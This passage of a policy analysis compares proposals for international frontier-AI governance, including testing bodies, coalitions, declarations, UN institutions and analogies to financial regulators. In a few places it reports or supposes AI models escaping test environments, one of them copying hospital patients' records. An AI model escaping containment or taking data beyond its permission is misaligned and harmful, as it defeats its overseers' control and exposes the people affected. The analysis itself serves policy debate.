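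### What FINRA has that the Authority lacks

FINRA is a private body backed by law. A firm that sells securities to the American public must normally belong to it, so expulsion ends that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. By contrast, an AI developer that disliked the Authority's findings could resign and keep selling its model. Insurers or large customers could deter resignation, but only if they were willing to refuse to deal with developers that lacked the Authority's approval.

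Even with its legal powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA's former head of enforcement thought its fines were too low, because some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them from time to time than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no high-risk firms "restricted" in the first year it could, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label.

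The size of a fine would matter in AI too. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early, with a 20% chance of being caught. Skipping the test would lose money on average only if the fine exceeded $250 million. California's maximum is far lower, at $1 million per violation.

The lack of federal oversight also creates a legal problem, because competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking American antitrust law. Courts have given stock exchanges and similar bodies some protection from antitrust claims, largely because the SEC supervises them. As a purely private body, the Authority would have no such supervisor, so organising the slowdown that Hassabis wanted to make possible would be legally risky.

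Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the safety organisation LawZero, accepted that starting with voluntary tests was pragmatic but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. The White House's withdrawal removed the most obvious route from voluntary to compulsory testing.

### A coalition led by the United States

AI executives called for global standards for advanced models at the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June. Over lunch with heads of government, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an international forum to set them, potentially under American leadership, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei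 urged countries not to "splinter". On 21 September, OpenAI again called for the United States to lead a coalition (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026).

Supporters of the coalition point out that most leading developers are American. Washington can therefore require tests before a model leaves the country, which no other government can do reliably. Supporters also argue that democracies agree on enough to write common standards, and that these would keep allies supplied with models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters after the lunch that standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models.

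Lehane's remark came five days after the Commerce Department cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. If access depends on meeting American-led standards, countries as well as companies could be penalized for breaching them. If a government rejected the coalition's rules, its hospitals and banks might no longer be able to buy the best models. The threat of losing access would give governments a reason to comply, but it would also lead allies to distrust the standards.

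Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has a related worry, that whoever owns the standards gains a foothold in foreign markets. If a US-led body required a month of testing before release, for example, Mistral might have to give it an unreleased model while competing with the American companies that helped design the tests. European customers would then come to ask for the American certificate. Mensch has a commercial interest, since a standard written in Europe would probably suit Mistral better. But Nguyen and colleagues, who write from Washington, also expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry decide international standards.

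Defenders of the coalition can answer that allies would help write the rules. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired. In 2011 the Board named 29 banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, and national regulators then made them hold extra capital. An AI forum could keep a list of frontier developers and leave each government to impose duties on them. Carney's comparison suggests a more equal body than the one Hassabis described, because the Board has no legal power over its members and the United States is only one of them.

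The coalition remains a proposal. The G7 leaders agreed at Évian to share evaluations and common assessment standards, but they did not create a body to write the standards. Trump opposes robust regulation, so the United States seems unlikely to lead a coalition with compulsory tests.

### A wider group of states

Countries that host no leading developer can still suffer from what a model does, which is the starting point for a broader group. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the European Commission, made three demands in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By the next day, 22 September, the number of countries had risen to 21. The signatories asked for:

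1. companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified outside evaluators enough access;
2. governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation;
3. UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

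These demands assume that AI incidents cross borders, that companies acting alone will not test enough, and that many states together can demand more than one state can alone. The summer's escapes from test environments support the first assumption, and developers' uneven publication of the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul supports the second. The third is the weakest, because the call lacked the governments with direct authority over most leading developers. Stanciuc noted when it appeared that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

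The text also doesn't specify who would make testing mandatory. It addresses that demand to companies, which cannot impose a legal duty on themselves. Eight of the 20 original countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires evaluation of the most capable models, so the call partly repeats existing law there. Mandatory testing in Kenya or Singapore would require new legislation or the proposed institution.

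France brought in some of the absent states seven weeks later. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call, which France, the UK and Japan signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has an earlier list of six states and ten companies, the same nine plus Sakana AI.

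Signatory developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down the models they control, even during training. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them, which is the most useful promise in the text for anyone comparing tests.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The text supports the complaint, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. Where an authority has set none, as is the case for the US federal government on frontier models, this commitment requires nothing. Outside evaluation is required only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".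 However, a company that has publicly accepted oversight by national authorities will find it harder to oppose a law that requires it.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Google, one of the three companies behind the planned Authority, did not sign either.

Britain hopes to reach both the United States and China through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Its proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) linked the plan to the Paris meeting. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so an agreement there would have far better coverage than either declaration. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of those members could have a sentence it disliked removed. The most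 likely result is a widely signed text that imposes few duties, unless Britain first agrees something more demanding with a smaller group.

### The United Nations and China's organisation

A universal body has the best claim to speak for people who will live with AI but have no say over its makers. The argument for one runs as follows:

1. Everyone bears some of the risk from frontier models.
2. People should have a say, through their governments, in rules about risks they bear.
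3. Only a universal body gives every government a say.
4. So a universal body should set the standards, or at least approve them.

The conclusion holds only if such a body could also do the work. The UN began in August 2025, when the General Assembly created two institutions with no power to set standards. The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither institution can inspect a model or penalise a company, and their mandate excludes military AI.

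The United States voted against the membership of the UN's AI panel in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved it 117 to 2. A panel can still influence governments that dislike it if its findings are good. The UN's climate panel has no power over emissions, yet states have based treaties on its reports. But climate negotiators had decades of measurements from many countries, while the AI panel depends heavily on a few companies for evidence about unreleased models, which no one is required to provide.

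At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that have few. Those countries' votes on test standards can mean little until they are able to run tests. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the one-year deadline.

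In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as an alternative venue for setting standards. Its aims include aligning countries' governance rules and technical standards. A year later, in a speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI and offered Chinese technology and training to developing countries. Kahn reports that the speech also supported China's push to shape global governance through the organisation.

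This is a practical offer for a government that cannot afford American models or fears losing access to them. It also raises Mensch's worry in another form, since engineers who train on Chinese models may come to treat Chinese methods as the norm. The UN gives smaller states more protection against that, because neither China nor the United States runs its General Assembly. Like a US-led coalition, China's organisation may move faster because one powerful member pays for the work and sets its direction.

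### Lessons from money laundering and banking

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments should accept the companies' offer only if government and civil society take part and the resulting framework is enforceable. He calls voluntary compliance "only a suggestion, not a standard", so his proposal amounts to regulation built on standards.

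Wheeler's models are the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which writes rules for banks. Central bankers founded the committee in 1974, although Brookings dates it to the years after the 2008 crisis. That crisis led to the committee's third set of capital rules, Basel III.

| Body | What it requires | Who checks | What failure costs |
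|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokers follow its rules of conduct | FINRA, under the SEC | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| FATF | Countries have and use laws against money laundering | Experts from other members | A place on a public list, which makes banks wary |
| Basel Committee | Banks hold enough capital for their risks | National bank supervisors | Restrictions on the bank |

The lists published by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put pressure on governments even though FATF cannot fine them. Banks elsewhere treat payments to and from a listed country as riskier, which makes them slower and more expensive. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on FATF's "grey list" reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national output. The penalty comes from thousands of private decisions, and a government can end it by fixing its laws.

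Access to advanced chips, cloud computing and the best models could provide leverage for AI standards, as access to banking does for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). If the main suppliers asked more questions of developers in countries with no testing rules, those countries would have a reason to adopt some. But a few American companies control most of these supplies, and the US government can cut off access on its own, as allies experienced in June. An AI equivalent of the FATF would need a shared procedure for listing countries and removing them from the list.

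The Basel Committee's banking standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Its first accord, in 1988, succeeded partly because the United States and Britain had agreed on capital rules the year before and could have applied them to foreign banks in New York and London. That gave other countries good reason to join a common agreement. The EU could use its market in a similar way, since its AI Act already covers foreign developers who sell there.

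Bank supervisors also had a numerical standard to enforce. The 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their loans, adjusted for risk. No equivalent figure exists for frontier models. The closest would be a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a weapon, but evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure that help.

From 2004 the Basel Committee let large banks estimate many of their risks with their own models. Banks with similar loans arrived at very different figures, and in 2017 the committee limited how far those models could reduce a bank's required capital. AI developers also set their own risk tiers today, under the EU's Code of Practice and California's law. If the banks' experience is a guide, regulators will eventually want a common minimum for those tiers.

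Peer pressure does not always work, even in banking. In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers found that the EU's capital rules departed materially from Basel III, and no penalty followed. The system survived because national supervisors were already enforcing most of its rules. Wheeler is therefore right about the need for enforcement, but the proposal leaves enforcement, its hardest part, to national governments, most of which have no AI supervisor with a bank regulator's powers.

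Wheeler's priorities add a difficulty, because the standards Brookings describes would cover how companies treat competitors, such as whether they give application developers fair access to computing power. These may be good rules, but they would do little to stop someone from using a model to help make a weapon, and they would give the companies new reasons to resist. A body that began with testing and incident reports would have a narrower job and a better chance of reaching agreement.

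### The one binding treaty

States have already negotiated one AI treaty that is meant to be binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the UK and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, but China has not signed.

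The convention requires each party to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must provide for transparency, oversight and accountability, and people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must have a way to complain. Parties must also identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. The treaty sets no test for frontier models and no limit on what they may do.

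Its exemptions matter more for frontier AI than its duties do:

- A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside it altogether.
- Research on systems not yet in use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- The full duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures".

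Suppose a frontier model escapes during a test and copies patients' records from a hospital. The research exemption would probably not apply, because the test interfered with the patients' privacy. The convention would oblige the state to have suitable measures, but it would not penalise the developer. The state could argue that its ordinary computer crime and privacy laws were enough. If another party disagreed, the two would try to negotiate a settlement.

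The convention enters into force once five states have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. Signing does not bind a country to the full duties, so the treaty had changed little by then. The drafters won American and British signatures partly by letting states choose how to deal with private companies, but a frontier AI treaty would most need firm rules on those companies.

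### Can any of them work without China?

China takes part in all the international financial bodies that supporters of AI standards cite. It joined FATF in 2007 and the Basel Committee in 2009, and it belongs to the Financial Stability Board. FATF and the Basel Committee began without it, which suggests that a smaller group can start setting AI standards if it allows China to join later.

How much that group could achieve depends on the standard. Testing before release would be useful even if only American developers did it, because they make most of the strongest models. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind in the UK institute's hacking tests. If a 30-day review delayed every American release by a full month, it would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The time could let hospitals and power companies repair weaknesses before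 models with similar abilities became free to download.

Limits on open-weight models would be hard to enforce. Under Hassabis's plan, foreign developers would have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. A Chinese company that lost American customers could still publish its model's weights, and anyone in the United States could download them from a server abroad. A coordinated slowdown would be even harder to achieve, since a one-year pause would last longer than the measured American lead. American companies would be unlikely to accept a pause unless they could check that Chinese developers had also stopped. Kahn points out that even a scheme that included Chinese companies might miss a model built for the army, because its developers would never need permission to sell it.

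China's government has its own reasons to want some common rules, since an AI agent that escapes in Shenzhen can damage Chinese networks first. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and it votes on AI standards at ISO and IEC. In September 2026 the United States was exploring a hotline with China for AI emergencies. A hotline needs only an agreed description of an incident and someone to answer, so the two governments could set one up without first agreeing on how to test a model or trusting each other's inspectors.
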